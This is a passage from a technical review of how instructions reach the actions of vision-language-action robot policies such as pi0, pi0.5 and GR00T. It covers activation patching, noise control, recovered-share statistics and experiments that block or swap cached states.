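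Patching in states from other tasks tests whether the effect is specific to the donor instruction. A donor instruction for the milk should move the arm towards the milk. If the states for orange juice or ketchup move it the same way, the patch has disrupted the original plan without conveying a new one. Chen and colleagues run this test by patching in each of ten candidate instructions and comparing the resulting change with the expert movement for every task. Repeating a patch with several donors from the same task also helps, because a single donor may be unusual.

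The last control is a filler, a string with no task content and the same number of tokens as the instruction. Unlike an empty prompt, it preserves the sequence length, the rotations and the positions of the action tokens. Using the filler as the prompt shows what the policy does without the instruction's content on either route. Using it as the donor in a cache-only edit removes that content from the direct route only. In pi0, the filler's states still absorb information about the scene when they are computed from the recipient's images, so the edit keeps much of that information, whereas masking or zeroing would discard it along with the words. A filler can also fall outside the policy's training distribution or happen to resemble a training instruction, so it is safer to use several and compare the results.

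## Measuring how much of the instruction survives in the action

Given the same images and instruction twice, pi0 produces two different action chunks because each run starts from fresh noise. A patched chunk may therefore differ from an unpatched one because of the noise alone. After controlling the noise, the experimenter still has to choose what to compare and how to tell whether a changed movement follows the copied instruction.

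### Starting every run from the same noise

A patching experiment usually compares three runs. The clean run (the donor) has the instruction of interest, and the corrupted run (the recipient) has a filler or a different instruction. The patched run repeats the corrupted run with some states copied from the clean one. All three should start from the same noise sample, so that subtracting one action chunk from another cancels much of the variation from the noise and small effects can be detected with fewer samples.

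Grant and colleagues met an extreme case of mismatched noise in pi0.5. They replaced the residual stream in the last two layers of the action expert with states recorded during another task, the source. This forced the velocity at every denoising step to equal the source's. Those velocities add up to the source's finished chunk minus its own noise, so a run that starts from other noise ends at

x(1) = A_source + (ε_run − ε_source)

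The result matched the source action exactly when the source's noise was reused. Two fresh noise draws gave errors of 2.18 and 3.73, both more than twice the action's norm of 1.03. On a real arm, mismatched noise weakened the edit's effect and made the gripper commands too large, so the researchers reused the source's noise there, but not in their simulated rollouts. An edit to instruction states still lets the action expert respond to its own noise, so the error should be smaller, but it would still make the comparison less precise.

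A single noise sample is not enough to evaluate a patch, because the noise can influence which movement the policy produces. *ε̃* (2026), a paper on directional bias from initial noise, describes methods that steer a frozen policy only by choosing its noise, including Golden Ticket, which searches for a single noise vector that works well across many observations. A patch might succeed with a noise sample that already biases the policy toward the donor's movement and fail with most others. Sometimes, though, the noise has little effect. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that the outputs of an ordinary diffusion policy covered only 2.6 distinct expert chunks on average across ten seeds, and only one chunk in three of those seeds. Where the noise matters this little, extra episodes are better used to test new scenes.

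Drawing a few noise samples per observation shows which case applies. Zhang and colleagues plot 32 samples from one state to show how an edit shifts the set of predicted actions, but their main results use a single noise seed. The samples should come from the noise distribution used in training, which is not always independent Gaussian. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the winning entry in a household robotics challenge, trains pi0.5 with noise that partly matches the correlations between real actions.

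### Velocity, action chunk and rollout

The quickest comparison uses only the predicted velocity. The experimenter fixes a noisy action and a time τ, evaluates the action expert with and without the edit, and takes the difference. Zhang and colleagues measure each route's contribution this way. Wulff and Cangelosi also use the predicted velocity, but they measure how a patch changes its flow-matching loss against the original demonstration. Any difference comes from the edit, since everything else is the same. However, the result depends on the chosen noisy action and τ, and later denoising steps may cancel or amplify the difference.

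The finished action chunk includes those later steps. Write v for the unedited velocity and w for the edited one, and let x and y be the noisy actions in the unedited and the edited run. With the same starting noise, the difference between the chunks is δ Σ [w(y) − v(x)], which splits into

δ Σ [w(y) − v(y)] + δ Σ [v(y) − v(x)]

where each sum runs over the denoising steps. The left-hand sum is the edit's effect at a given noisy action, which a velocity comparison measures. The right-hand sum is the unedited network's response to a noisy action that the edit has already moved. It can have the opposite sign and undo most of the edit.

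Comparing whole chunks can still mislead, because the robot rarely executes the whole chunk. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, pi0.5 predicts ten actions and executes five before planning again, and SmolVLA executes ten of its 50. A difference confined to the actions that aren't executed doesn't affect the robot's movement. An average distance also combines translation, rotation and gripper commands, even though closing the gripper one action too early may matter more than a large change in wrist angle. The edits to pi0.5's action tokens showed that a smaller change in the actions can cause a larger drop in success rate.

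Only a full rollout shows whether the robot does the task. After the first chunk, the arm is in a slightly different place than in the unpatched run, so the cameras record different images and the backbone computes different states. A deviation of a few millimetres can grow until the gripper misses the bowl. Replanning can also correct the deviation, in which case the success rate doesn't reveal that the edit changed every chunk. Success is a yes-or-no outcome, so detecting a moderate effect takes many episodes. Matching the noise between runs helps less after they diverge, because the action expert then receives the same noise with different observations. The experimenter also needs repeated runs of the unedited policy, because GPU variation alone can change the outcome.

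### The recovered share

Raw scores are hard to compare between tasks, because some corrupted instructions do more damage than others. A common remedy is to express the patched score as a fraction of the gap between the corrupted and clean scores:

recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the robot succeeds in 90% of clean episodes, 10% of corrupted ones and 50% of patched ones. The patch then recovers (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or half, of the lost performance, which doesn't mean that it recovers half of the instruction's information. The patch could restore the whole task in half of the scenes, or it could convey the right object in every scene but leave the arm so inaccurate that it fails to grasp the object half the time.

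Scores of 14% with the true instruction, 10% with a filler and 12% with the patch also give a share of one half, but the true instruction and the filler are only four points apart. If each score comes from 50 episodes, one more patched success adds two points and raises the share from 0.5 to 1. In the original example, it would raise the share to only 0.525. The share can also fall below 0 or exceed 1. When Grant and colleagues edited the backbone states of GR00T N1.5, the model completed 93 of 100 episodes, against 91 with the true instruction and 3 with a filler. That gives a share of 1.02, but a difference of two episodes could easily be due to chance.

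An interval shows how much weight a share can bear. If the true share is r, the patched score should equal r times the clean score plus (1 − r) times the corrupted score. Fieller's method, a standard way to get an interval for a ratio, tests every possible r and keeps the values that the data do not reject. For success rates p (patched), c (clean) and k (corrupted), the 95% interval contains each r for which

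(p − rc − (1 − r)k)² ≤ 1.96² · (V_p + r²V_c + (1 − r)²V_k)

where a success rate s from n independent episodes has variance V = s(1 − s)/n. With 100 episodes per condition, the scores of 90%, 10% and 50% give an interval from 0.37 to 0.63. For 14%, 10% and 12%, every number passes the test, so the data do not constrain the share at all.

The same problem appears in real results. Grant and colleagues deleted pi0.5's instruction and copied in the states of all backbone layers from runs that had an instruction. They ran 50 episodes per condition in each suite. The table adds intervals calculated with the formula above.

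| Suite | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovered share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 90% | 6% | 80% | 0.88 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Object | 92% | 22% | 70% | 0.69 | 0.48 to 0.89 |
| Spatial | 88% | 62% | 78% | 0.62 | −0.11 to 1.25 |

The Spatial result is compatible with both no recovery and complete recovery, even though its share is similar to Object's. pi0.5 often succeeds on Spatial without an instruction, so the patch has little to restore. In their own test, Grant and colleagues also found no significant difference between the patched and corrupted Spatial runs (p = 0.13).

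These intervals are probably too narrow, because robot episodes are often not independent. In one set of Grant and colleagues' tests, all 50 episodes of a task began from the same initial state, so 500 episodes covered only ten layouts. In a long task, pi0.5 failed with all 25 seeds in one consecutive range but succeeded with 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring ranges. A bootstrap can account for this clustering if the experimenter draws whole tasks or layouts at random with replacement, keeps the clean, corrupted and patched runs of each one together, and recomputes the share. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from several thousand repetitions. It will be rough with only ten tasks, but this method also makes use of the paired noise.

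Pooling the scores across tasks before dividing is safer than averaging a separate share for each task. If the corrupted run already succeeds on a task, the gap is near zero, and dividing by it can produce a share large enough to dominate the average. For this reason, Grant and colleagues excluded one X-VLA task that the policy completed even with a filler instruction.

### Restoring and disrupting

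The recovered share measures whether a set of states is sufficient to restore the action. A test of necessity starts from the clean run and measures how much performance drops when the experimenter replaces or blocks those states. If the instruction can reach the action by two routes, the results depend on whether one route is enough or the action needs both.

| Edit to one route | Either route is enough | Both routes are needed |
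|---|---|---|
| Restore it in a corrupted run | The task succeeds | The task still fails |
| Disrupt it in a clean run | The task still succeeds | The task fails |

A disruption experiment alone would miss both routes in the middle column, because each compensates for the loss of the other, and a restoration experiment alone would miss both in the right-hand column. Disrupting the two routes separately and then together distinguishes the cases. The routes are redundant if disrupting either one alone does no harm but disrupting both does.

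Grant and colleagues' filler experiment is a clear example of restoration. With a filler as the prompt, pi0.5 completed the chosen Goal task in 12 of 150 episodes. When they kept the filler but replaced the states at the instruction positions in one backbone layer with their averages under the true instruction, it completed 137. It completed 139 with the true instruction as the prompt, so the recovered share is 0.98. Those states are therefore enough to supply the goal, but this was an upstream edit, so the information could have reached the action expert by either route. Because the filler contains no competing goal, a patch that succeeds against it might still fail against a real instruction for another task.

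Zhang and colleagues' direct cut is a disruption experiment that stops pi0.5's action tokens from attending to the instruction. In the original LIBERO scenes, the model still reached for the correct object in 199 of 200 episodes. The direct route is not needed in those scenes, but it may still be active and steer the model toward the same object as the image route. It may also be needed in other layouts, so it needs testing there too.

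Later layers can also compensate for damage, an effect known in language model research as self-repair or the "Hydra effect". Wulff and Cangelosi suggest this may be why corrupting the instruction sometimes lowered the loss in late layers. A small drop after a disruption can therefore underestimate what the states normally contribute.

### A changed action or a followed instruction

A patch can change the movement greatly without conveying the donor's instruction. In a control experiment on pi0.5, Grant and colleagues replaced states in the action expert with random vectors of the same length as the real ones. The robot failed in all 50 episodes, and on average its actions resembled neither the original task nor the task the real states came from. Judged only by the drop in success, this would have counted as a very strong effect.

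For action chunks, the remedy is to measure the direction of the change. Let A_r be the recipient's chunk, A_d the donor instruction's chunk in the same scene, and A_p the patched chunk, all from the same noise. The progress towards the donor's movement is

s = (A_p − A_r) · (A_d − A_r) / ‖A_d − A_r‖²

This is a recovered share for movements, with s = 0 for no progress and s = 1 for the full distance. Suppose the donor instruction changes a two-number action by (2, 0). A patch that changes it by (1, 0) has s = 0.5, while a patch that changes it by (0, 2) has s = 0, even though that change is twice as large. If the donor and recipient instructions produce nearly the same chunk, the denominator is small and s becomes as unstable as any other recovered share. This can easily happen at the start of an episode, when many tasks may begin with the same arm movement.

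In a similar check, Zhang and colleagues compared the image route's contribution to the velocity with the direction from the gripper to the requested object. For most of the ten objects they tested, the contribution pointed towards the object, but for the barbecue sauce it had no reliable direction.

Where the gripper goes in a rollout is often a better measure of instruction following than task success. Zhang and colleagues record where the gripper first closes and count a "reach" if it closes on the requested object. For tasks without a grasp, such as pushing a plate, they use the first contact. When they moved the objects in the Spatial suite, pi0 reached the requested one in 90.0% of episodes but completed only 8.4% of the tasks. Most of the failures came after the first grasp, so the success rate alone greatly understates how often the policy followed the instruction.

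The arm can also reach a moved object by repeating a movement learned in training. This was possible in two of five tasks with a moved object, because the new position was where another task's object had stood during training. Excluding those cases reduced pi0.5's count from 42 to 29 of 200. An experimenter can avoid the ambiguity by choosing positions that no training task used.

The apparent effect of an instruction also depends on when in the episode it is measured. Every task in the Object suite ends at the basket, so a robot that fetched a different object could still finish in the same place. In 220 episodes from that suite, Grant and colleagues found that the name in the instruction had no detectable effect on the arm's final position (p = 0.247). Zhang and colleagues recorded the first gripper close instead and found that the name did have an effect: when they requested another object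 in an unchanged scene, pi0.5 usually went to the place where that object had stood in training. Summary scores also depend on which quantity is used. Grant and colleagues' override rate, which compares a patched movement with those of the two tasks, is 57.0% for GR00T when based on actions and 6.7% when based on the gripper's velocity.

### Editing only some denoising steps

The action expert reads the cached states at every denoising step, so a cache-only edit normally affects every step. An experimenter can limit the edit to certain steps by computing one cache for the recipient and one for the donor, then choosing between them at each step. This shows at which steps the instruction affects the action, but the results are easy to misread.

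An example with a single number makes the difficulty visible. Write a for the target and t for the time. Rearranging the flow-matching line, x = ta + (1 − t)ε, then gives the velocity in terms of x:

v = a − ε = (a − x) / (1 − t)

*Unrolled Flow Models for Reasoning* (2026) uses the same formula with the network's predicted endpoint in place of *a*. In a simple example, the original instruction sets the target to 1 and the donor instruction sets it to −1. Sampling starts at *x* = 0 and takes four steps of 0.25. In *GR00T N1*, Bjorck, Castañeda and colleagues (2025) found that four steps worked well on all their robots.

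| Value of x after | Original throughout | Donor in steps 1 and 2 | Donor in step 4 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Step 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Step 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With the donor in the first two steps, x moves to −0.5. The original target then returns at t = 0.5, where the velocity is (1 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 3, and x rises to 0.25 and finally to 1, as it would without the edit. With the donor in the last step alone, the velocity is (−1 − 0.75) / 0.25 = −7, and x drops from 0.75 to −1. The last step always lands on the current target because its length, 0.25, equals the remaining time 1 − t, so the earlier steps don't affect the final value of x in this example.

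This happens because the target depends only on the instruction. In a real policy, the predicted endpoint also depends on the noisy action, and this can reverse the result. Suppose the image allows two movements, and a chunk consists of 50 numbers that are all 1 in one movement and all −1 in the other. The original instruction favours the first movement by 55 to 1, and the donor instruction favours the second by the same odds. The noisy chunk is now evidence about the movement as well. With Gaussian noise, an ideal network would multiply the odds for the first movement by

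exp(2tS / (1 − t)²)

where S is the sum of the 50 numbers. At t = 0 the factor is 1, so the instruction alone decides. If the donor is active only in the first step and every number starts at 0, each moves to −0.24. At t = 0.25, the noisy chunk then favours the donor's movement by about 45,000 to 1. The original instruction returns with odds of 55 to 1 on its side, which is far too little, and the chunk continues to −1. A donor instruction that appears only in the last step changes nothing, because by then the chunk is overwhelming evidence for the original movement.

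With one number instead of 50, the noisy value would favour the donor's movement by only 1.24 to 1, and the original instruction would outweigh it. An early choice is therefore hard to reverse when many parts of the chunk indicate the same movement, but easier when the instruction nearly rules out the alternative. Random starting noise can also change the outcome, which is another reason to use several draws. A trained network only approximates these odds, and its training included few examples that pair a noisy action resembling one task with the instruction for another.

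In the closest experiment to date, the instruction had nearly all its effect in the first of 20 denoising steps. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, studied a world action model, a policy that jointly models how the scene will change and what the robot will do. They patched the instruction at selected steps and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means none. Patching the first step alone gave 0.95, patching steps 2 through 20 gave 0.13, and patching steps 3 through 20 gave 0.00. Transferring the donor's partly denoised state after the first step gave 0.96, so that state already contained nearly everything that determined the outcome. This timing may not carry over to pi0 and GR00T, because this kind of model reads the instruction through separate cross-attention layers and its architecture differs from theirs in other ways too.

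The evidence for pi0 and GR00T is less direct. *StairVLA* (Yuan, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that pi0's attention shifts from the instruction towards the images as denoising proceeds, and that GR00T's partly denoised actions already achieve substantial task success. Its system stops a GR00T-style policy 97% of the way through denoising, and a smaller network finishes the actions using newer images. This succeeded in 97.8% of LIBERO episodes, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary policy. Extra instruction tokens helped the smaller network only at higher noise levels. These results are consistent with the movement being set early in denoising, but attention weights do not measure influence, and the smaller network also receives compressed backbone states that may contain the instruction.

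No published study appears to have patched instruction states at selected denoising steps in pi0 or GR00T. The tools exist, since *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) records the activations of pi0.5's action expert at each of its ten steps. A test could switch from the donor's cache to the recipient's after one step, after two, and so on, then repeat the series starting with the recipient's cache. If the movement depends on whichever cache comes last, the policy resembles the one-number example. If it depends on the cache used in the first few steps, the early choice that Ji and colleagues found would extend to these policies.

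## Giving the policy the states of another instruction

Suppose a robot's prompt contains only blanks, but the states at the text positions are copied from runs in which the prompt named a task. If the robot then does that task, the copied states were enough to specify it. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, ran this experiment on pi0, and Grant and colleagues later ran a version with more controls on pi0.5 and four other policies. Chen and colleagues replaced everything the action expert reads from the backbone. The copied states had large effects in all three studies, but the edits blocked neither the direct route nor the image route.

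### Average states under a blank prompt

To obtain the states for one task, Li runs pi0 on the observations from 20 training demonstrations, with the correct instruction as the prompt. Li records the hidden states at the text positions in every layer and averages them over all time steps of all demonstrations, which gives one vector μ(l, j) for each layer l and text position j. Li calls the set of these vectors the task's "text latent".

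In the test run, pi0 receives live images as usual, but every token of the prompt is a space. At each policy call, Li adds the averages to the hidden states at the text positions:

h(l, j) ← h(l, j) + μ(l, j)

Li ran ten tasks per suite, ten times each, and took the true-instruction scores from pi0's official results. The table adds recovered shares and their 95% intervals, calculated with Fieller's method as if each score came from 100 independent episodes.

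| Suite | True instruction | Blank prompt | Blank prompt plus copied states | Recovered share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 98% | 28% | 94% | 0.94 | 0.87 to 1.02 |
| Goal | 95% | 16% | 82% | 0.84 | 0.73 to 0.94 |
| Spatial | 97% | 23% | 81% | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.90 |

The policy recovers most of its lost performance in every suite. Completely masking the text positions gives a slightly different baseline (11%, 14% and 24%), but the share of performance recovered hardly changes.

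The Object suite has the highest share, but it is the weakest evidence that the states specify an object. In training, five of its ten targets were in the centre of the scene and the other five were in the top-right corner. To test how much this matters, Li ran the whole suite with only two instructions, "pick up the cream cheese" for every target in the centre and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every target in the corner. Pi0 still succeeded in 94% of runs. The copied states may therefore have conveyed only which of two places to go to.

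Goal is a harder test because its ten tasks share one starting scene. States that only made the blank prompt look more like a normal sentence could not raise success from 16% to 82% there, since the policy would still have to guess the task. In Spatial, such states might get the policy about halfway, because it has only two bowls to choose from. Li's comparison doesn't include a run with another task's states, which would have measured this general benefit directly.

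The averages can also contain more than the instruction. Text tokens in pi0 attend to the images, so their states may include information about where objects were in the demonstrations. Averaging over time blurs information about the moving arm's position, but largely preserves the position of a bowl that stays still for half the episode. The test scenes have the same layout as the demonstrations, so a copied location would still be correct and would help the robot succeed.

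A second experiment makes it less likely that the policy needs this visual content. Li turned the averages back into words by choosing, for each text position, the vocabulary token whose embedding is most similar to μ(l, j). The resulting strings are mostly unreadable, with a few recognizable words such as "black", "cookie" and "stove". Used as ordinary prompts, the strings from the first layer gave 92% success on Object, 66% on Goal and 98% on Spatial. They worked better on Spatial than the added states did, although a string of tokens can hardly contain the coordinates of a bowl. Strings from the second layer gave 73%, 19% and 85%, so they no longer conveyed the task on Goal, the suite where language matters most. These strings enter the backbone like any other prompt, and both routes carry them.

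### Editing a single layer under a filler prompt

Li edited nearly every layer at once and took the donor states from demonstrations, whereas Grant and colleagues changed one backbone layer and took them from rollouts in the recipient's own scene. They recorded three rollouts with the true instruction and three with a filler instruction made of function words. In backbones with a causal mask, they also edited the tokens after the instruction, because those tokens could otherwise have carried information from the filler.

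The experiments compared three edits. A patch replaces the state at each instruction position with its average under the true instruction. A per-position difference adds to each state the average at that position under the true instruction minus the average under the filler. The third edit uses a single direction shared by all instruction positions. It restored the task in 113 of 150 episodes on pi0.5 but in none of 150 on SmolVLA. The table gives the other results as successes on the chosen task.

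| Policy | True instruction | Filler alone | Filler plus patch | Filler plus per-position difference | Filler plus random vector of equal length | Filler plus another task's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi0.5 | 139/150 | 12/150 | – | – | 6/150 | 2/150 |
| SmolVLA | 46/50 | 0/50 | 44/50 | 26/50 | 0/150 | 1/150 |
| X-VLA | 86/90 | 2/90 | – | 50/90 | 3/90 | 0/90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 91/100 | 3/100 | – | 93/100 | 10/100 | 0/100 |
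| OpenVLA-OFT | 30/30 | 6/30 | – | 8/30 | 6/30 | 0/30 |

On pi0.5, the patch gave the 137 successes in 150 episodes reported earlier.

pi0.5, GR00T and OpenVLA-OFT ran all ten Goal tasks. X-VLA ran nine of them and SmolVLA ran five Object tasks. The patch recovers nearly all of the lost performance on SmolVLA (0.96), as it does on pi0.5. The added difference restores GR00T completely, but recovers only 0.57 on both SmolVLA and X-VLA.

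The two controls rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that any edit of the right size makes the policy succeed more often. Random vectors leave success near the level of the filler, and edits from another task reduce it to almost nothing. On pi0.5, for example, the robot did the chosen task in 2 of 150 episodes with another task's edit, compared with 12 without an edit. One would expect this drop if the edit had given the robot a different goal.

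This result would also be expected if the edit had simply broken the policy, because Grant and colleagues counted only successes on the chosen task. They don't report whether the robot set off to do the other one. There is some reason to suspect that SmolVLA didn't. When Zhang and colleagues gave SmolVLA a real instruction for another object in an unchanged Object scene, the gripper still closed first at the original task's location in 167 of 200 episodes. If the versions of SmolVLA in the two studies behave alike, it should then have completed the original task fairly often with a copied instruction for another task. It did so in 1 of 150 episodes, hardly better than with the filler, so the edit probably didn't work as an instruction at all.

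The pi0.5 results have a smaller gap. Grant and colleagues' best result on pi0.5 comes from a patch, but they describe the other-task control as an added difference. The proper control would be to patch in another task's average states and score the result for both tasks.

The result also depends on which part of a layer is replaced. On SmolVLA, the successful patch replaces the whole residual stream. When Grant and colleagues replaced only the output of the layer's feed-forward part, the robot succeeded in 0 of 50 episodes. In early layers this output does not yet contain the instruction, and the patch leaves the filler's information in the residual stream.

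### What a patch deletes and an added difference keeps

At one instruction position, the edits in the two studies are

- patch: h ← μ_true
- added difference: h ← h + μ_true − μ_filler
- Li's edit: h ← h + μ_true

where h is the state in the current run, under a filler or blank prompt. An invented example with single numbers shows how they differ. Let the average state be 5 under the true instruction and 2 under the filler or blank prompt, and let the current state be 2.4. The extra 0.4 reflects something about this moment, perhaps where the arm is. The patch gives 5, the added difference gives 5.4, and Li's edit gives 7.4.

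The patch therefore deletes any information about the current scene that the instruction positions held by that layer. pi0.5 still succeeded in 137 of 150 episodes, so it evidently didn't need that information there. Later backbone layers can also restore some of it, because the instruction tokens attend to the live images again after the edit.

Adding a difference keeps the 0.4, but it works properly only if the instruction and the scene contribute to the state separately, so that the instruction's part can be changed without disturbing the scene's. If the network combines them in some other way, the sum may be a state that no prompt would produce. This may be the case for SmolVLA, which succeeded in 44 of 50 episodes with the patch but only 26 with the difference.

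Li's edit keeps the most of the blank state, because it adds to that state without removing any of it. The residual stream also carries each addition into the next layer, where Li adds another average, so the states can grow well beyond their usual size. pi0's backbone rescales every vector to a standard length before computing keys and values, which probably limits the distortion. The extra distortion could be one reason why Li recovered 0.84 on Goal while Grant and colleagues recovered 0.98, although the policies, prompts and donor runs also differ.

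For GR00T and X-VLA, the difference needs a separate vector for each position. When Grant and colleagues averaged these vectors over positions and added the average at every position, success fell from 93 to 24 of 100 episodes on GR00T and from 50 to 14 of 90 on X-VLA. The edit that works in these two policies is therefore more like a sentence, with different content at different words, than a general task signal.

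X-VLA's encoder lets text and image tokens attend to each other, so information from the instruction spreads into the image tokens. Grant and colleagues report that the edit works only if it covers the encoder's entire output. The 50 successes in 90 episodes therefore come from changing text and image positions together, not from changing the instruction positions alone.

### The failure on OpenVLA-OFT

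OpenVLA-OFT is the only policy in the group that did not respond to the added difference. It succeeded in 8 of 30 episodes with the difference added and in 6 with the filler alone, a recovered share of 0.08 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.32). Excluding the two tasks it sometimes solved with the filler alone, it succeeded in 2 of 24 episodes with the difference added, compared with all 24 with the true instruction.

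Grant and colleagues connect this to the architecture. OpenVLA-OFT has no separate action expert, so a single transformer both processes the instruction and computes the movement, and there may be no layer that represents the goal separately. That could be right, but the test covered only two layers, with three episodes per task, and did not include a patch. On pi0.5, a pilot at two layers had also found no effect, and the edit worked only when the researchers tried earlier layers.

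Another experiment by Grant and colleagues suggests that OpenVLA-OFT performs poorly with copied states in general. With an empty prompt, it completes 96% of Object episodes and 58% of Spatial ones. When they kept the prompt empty but overwrote a full layer with states recorded during a normal run of the same task, success fell to 14.6% and 14.4%. They list these figures as recovery, although the policy did far better without copied states. If states from the same task can do this much damage, a failed edit on this policy is weak evidence about where it stores the instruction.

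### Replacing everything the action expert reads

In the experiments so far, the recipient had no competing instruction and kept its own live images. Chen and colleagues changed both conditions. They used the 50 ordered pairs of Object suite tasks in which the donor's object also appears in the recipient's scene. For example, the robot faced the soup scene with the soup instruction, but at every policy call the researchers replaced pi0.5's whole prefix cache with one computed from the milk task's first frame and instruction. In GR00T N1.7, they replaced the backbone's output vectors in the same way. They ran four rollouts per pair with the donor cache and four with the recipient's own.

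| Outcome | pi0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper ends nearer the donor's object, own cache | 0/200 | 0/200 |
| Gripper ends nearer the donor's object, donor cache | 109/200 | 121/200 |
| Pairs redirected in all four rollouts | 25/50 | 28/50 |
| Pairs redirected in none | 21/50 | 19/50 |
| Recipient's task completed, own cache | 200/200 | 200/200 |
| Recipient's task completed, donor cache | 0/200 | 0/200 |
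| Donor's task completed, donor cache | 0/200 | 0/200 |

In all 50 pairs and on both policies, the arm also moved further towards the donor's object with the donor cache than with its own. Chen and colleagues conclude that the stored states influence which behaviour the policy selects, but they limit this claim to target-directed motion.

The swap also removes the live camera images. In pi0.5, the action expert has no separate input for the joint positions, so once the prefix is frozen, only the noise changes from one policy call to the next. Every chunk is then a new sample of the donor task's opening movement, wherever the arm is. Because the actions are displacements, the arm should keep moving in roughly the direction in which the donor task begins. The policy cannot detect that the arm has reached the milk, so it is unlikely to complete the task, however well the cache conveys the instruction.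 GR00T's action expert still receives the joint positions, but no new images.

Outdated states can make pi0.5 fail even when the instruction stays the same. In Liu's cache-reuse trials, it failed even when it computed a new cache in about a third of calls. Chen and colleagues never refreshed their donor cache. Their control runs completed the task every time, so the control cache was almost certainly updated with the live scene. The comparison therefore changes both the task and the freshness of the states. A control with the recipient's own cache, frozen at its first frame, would separate the two effects.

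The endpoint measure is also biased toward the donor. A completed control run leaves the gripper at the basket next to the recipient's object, so if the distances are measured to the objects' final positions, we would expect 0 of 200 control runs to end nearer the donor's object. Runs with a donor cache always fail, and the arm stops somewhere else. If the donor cache merely disrupted the arm's motion, the arm would end nearer the donor's object in some layouts and nearer the recipient's in others, probably with the same outcome in all four rollouts of a pair. All four outcomes match in 46 of the 50 pairs on pi0.5 and 47 on GR00T.

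The two training positions in the Object suite could explain many of the pairs that never redirected. If the soup and the milk stood in the same place in their own training scenes, the opening movement of the milk task would lead to the soup. The pair would then count as a failure even though the copied states had worked. This would also fit the fact that 14 of the 19 pairs that failed to redirect on GR00T also failed on pi0.5. Splitting the 50 pairs by whether the two targets share a training position would test this explanation, and injecting the cache of a third task would show how often a wrong donor produces the same endpoint.

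### The same swap with the scene held fixed

Chen and colleagues avoid most of these problems with a single-call experiment. They reuse the 45 Goal episodes from their cache comparison, in which pi0.5 did a familiar task instead of the requested one. For each of the ten Goal instructions, they compute a cache from the episode's own images, write its final layer into the run, and generate one action chunk. The resulting change in the chunk has an average cosine similarity of 0.44 with the expert movement for the copied instruction and 0.18 with the movements for the other tasks. A disruption unrelated to the copied instruction would not produce this difference, so the copied states pushed the action towards their own task.

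The effect is small, however. When the donor was the original task's instruction, swapping the final layer moved the action chunk closer to that task's expert movement in 87% of episodes, by an average of 0.018. Swapping all layers moved it closer by 0.547, about thirty times as much, although the chunk's first action ended up slightly further away.

The all-layer swap is a useful check, but it cannot show where the instruction is stored. With the images held fixed, the donor cache is exactly the one pi0.5 would have computed from the donor instruction. The action expert receives the instruction only through this cache, so the swap is equivalent to changing the prompt, apart from a possible shift in token positions. In the earlier notation, it produces F(T*, M*), where both the instruction states and the image states are computed with the donor instruction.

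The researchers also tested three pi0.5 models trained for a UR5e arm, using recorded camera frames. Swapping only the instruction inside the cache redirected the predicted chunk in about three quarters of 48 pairs, and swapping only the vision did so in about one fifth. Instruction content mattered more than the donor's images in these frames, which supports the researchers' reading of the rollout experiment. The result is evidence for the direct route if they swapped only the states at instruction positions, but the description doesn't make clear whether they did. They may instead have swapped in a whole cache recomputed with different words, which would also have changed the image states.

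### Overriding an instruction that is already there

Grant and colleagues note that their filler experiment supplies a missing goal and does not test whether the edit can override a competing one. A recipient with a real instruction is harder to redirect because any position, layer or route the edit misses still supplies the original goal.

There is little evidence on this harder case. Chen and colleagues' final-layer swap pushed the action against a competing instruction, but only slightly. Grant and colleagues overwrote the states of SmolVLA's vision-language model with states from a different task in a different scene. The movement resembled the donor's in 25.6% of cases, compared with 78.6% when they overwrote the action expert's states. When they replaced the vision-language states, the arm tended to stall until time ran out instead of reaching for something else. Since this swap also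 brings in the donor's images, it is unclear whether the stall comes from conflicting instructions or conflicting scenes.

### The missing experiment

None of these results shows that the copied instruction reached the action expert directly from the instruction positions. Grant and colleagues' patch on pi0.5 is an upstream edit, so the goal can spread to the image tokens from the next layer on. The patch would produce the same 137 successes if the action expert ignored the instruction positions. This is a realistic possibility because pi0.5 still reached for the correct object in nearly every episode of the original Object scenes when Zhang and colleagues cut the direct route to the action expert.

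Li's edit on pi0 has the same ambiguity, because the image tokens attend to the altered text states in every layer after the first addition. In GR00T N1.5, the edited states pass through the rest of the backbone and then through four self-attention layers where image tokens can attend to them. Chen and colleagues' swaps edit only the cache, but they replace the image positions as well as the instruction positions.

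A clean test would leave the backbone unchanged, replace only the cached keys and values at instruction positions with those from another instruction, and check which task the robot attempts. No published study appears to report this for pi0, pi0.5 or GR00T. The closest is Zhang and colleagues' mask check, in which overwriting the instruction's keys and values changed pi0.5's action chunk unless they had cut the direct route. This shows that the action expert uses the states at those positions. It does not show that states from another instruction would make the arm follow that instruction, because the check only measured whether the chunk changed. Swann and colleagues' interface patching could make this swap, but the redirection Zhang and colleagues cite from that work comes from swapping image tokens.

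The test would be easy to run on Grant and colleagues' setup. Their filler has as many tokens as the instruction, so the two caches can be combined position by position. One condition would take the instruction states from the true instruction and the image states from the filler run, and the other would do the reverse. The existing counts of 12 and 139 successes in 150 episodes would serve as the lower and upper baselines.

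If the first condition comes close to 139, the direct route alone can supply a missing goal. If it stays near 12 while the second rises, the patch on pi0.5 probably worked through the image tokens. If both conditions succeed, the routes are redundant. Both could also fail, if the action expert works only when the two routes agree. Repeating the swap with a real instruction for another task instead of the filler would then show which set of states determines the policy's actions when the two conflict.

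## Blocking the routes from the instruction to the action

Blocking experiments remove the instruction from a run that works, whereas the patching studies supplied a missing one. Deleting the prompt blocks both routes at once, while masking attention can block one and leave the other open.

### Deleting the prompt

The table gives success rates from the latest version of Grant and colleagues' study. Each rate for pi0.5 and SmolVLA comes from 500 episodes.

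| Policy | Suite | True instruction | Empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi0.5 | Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% |
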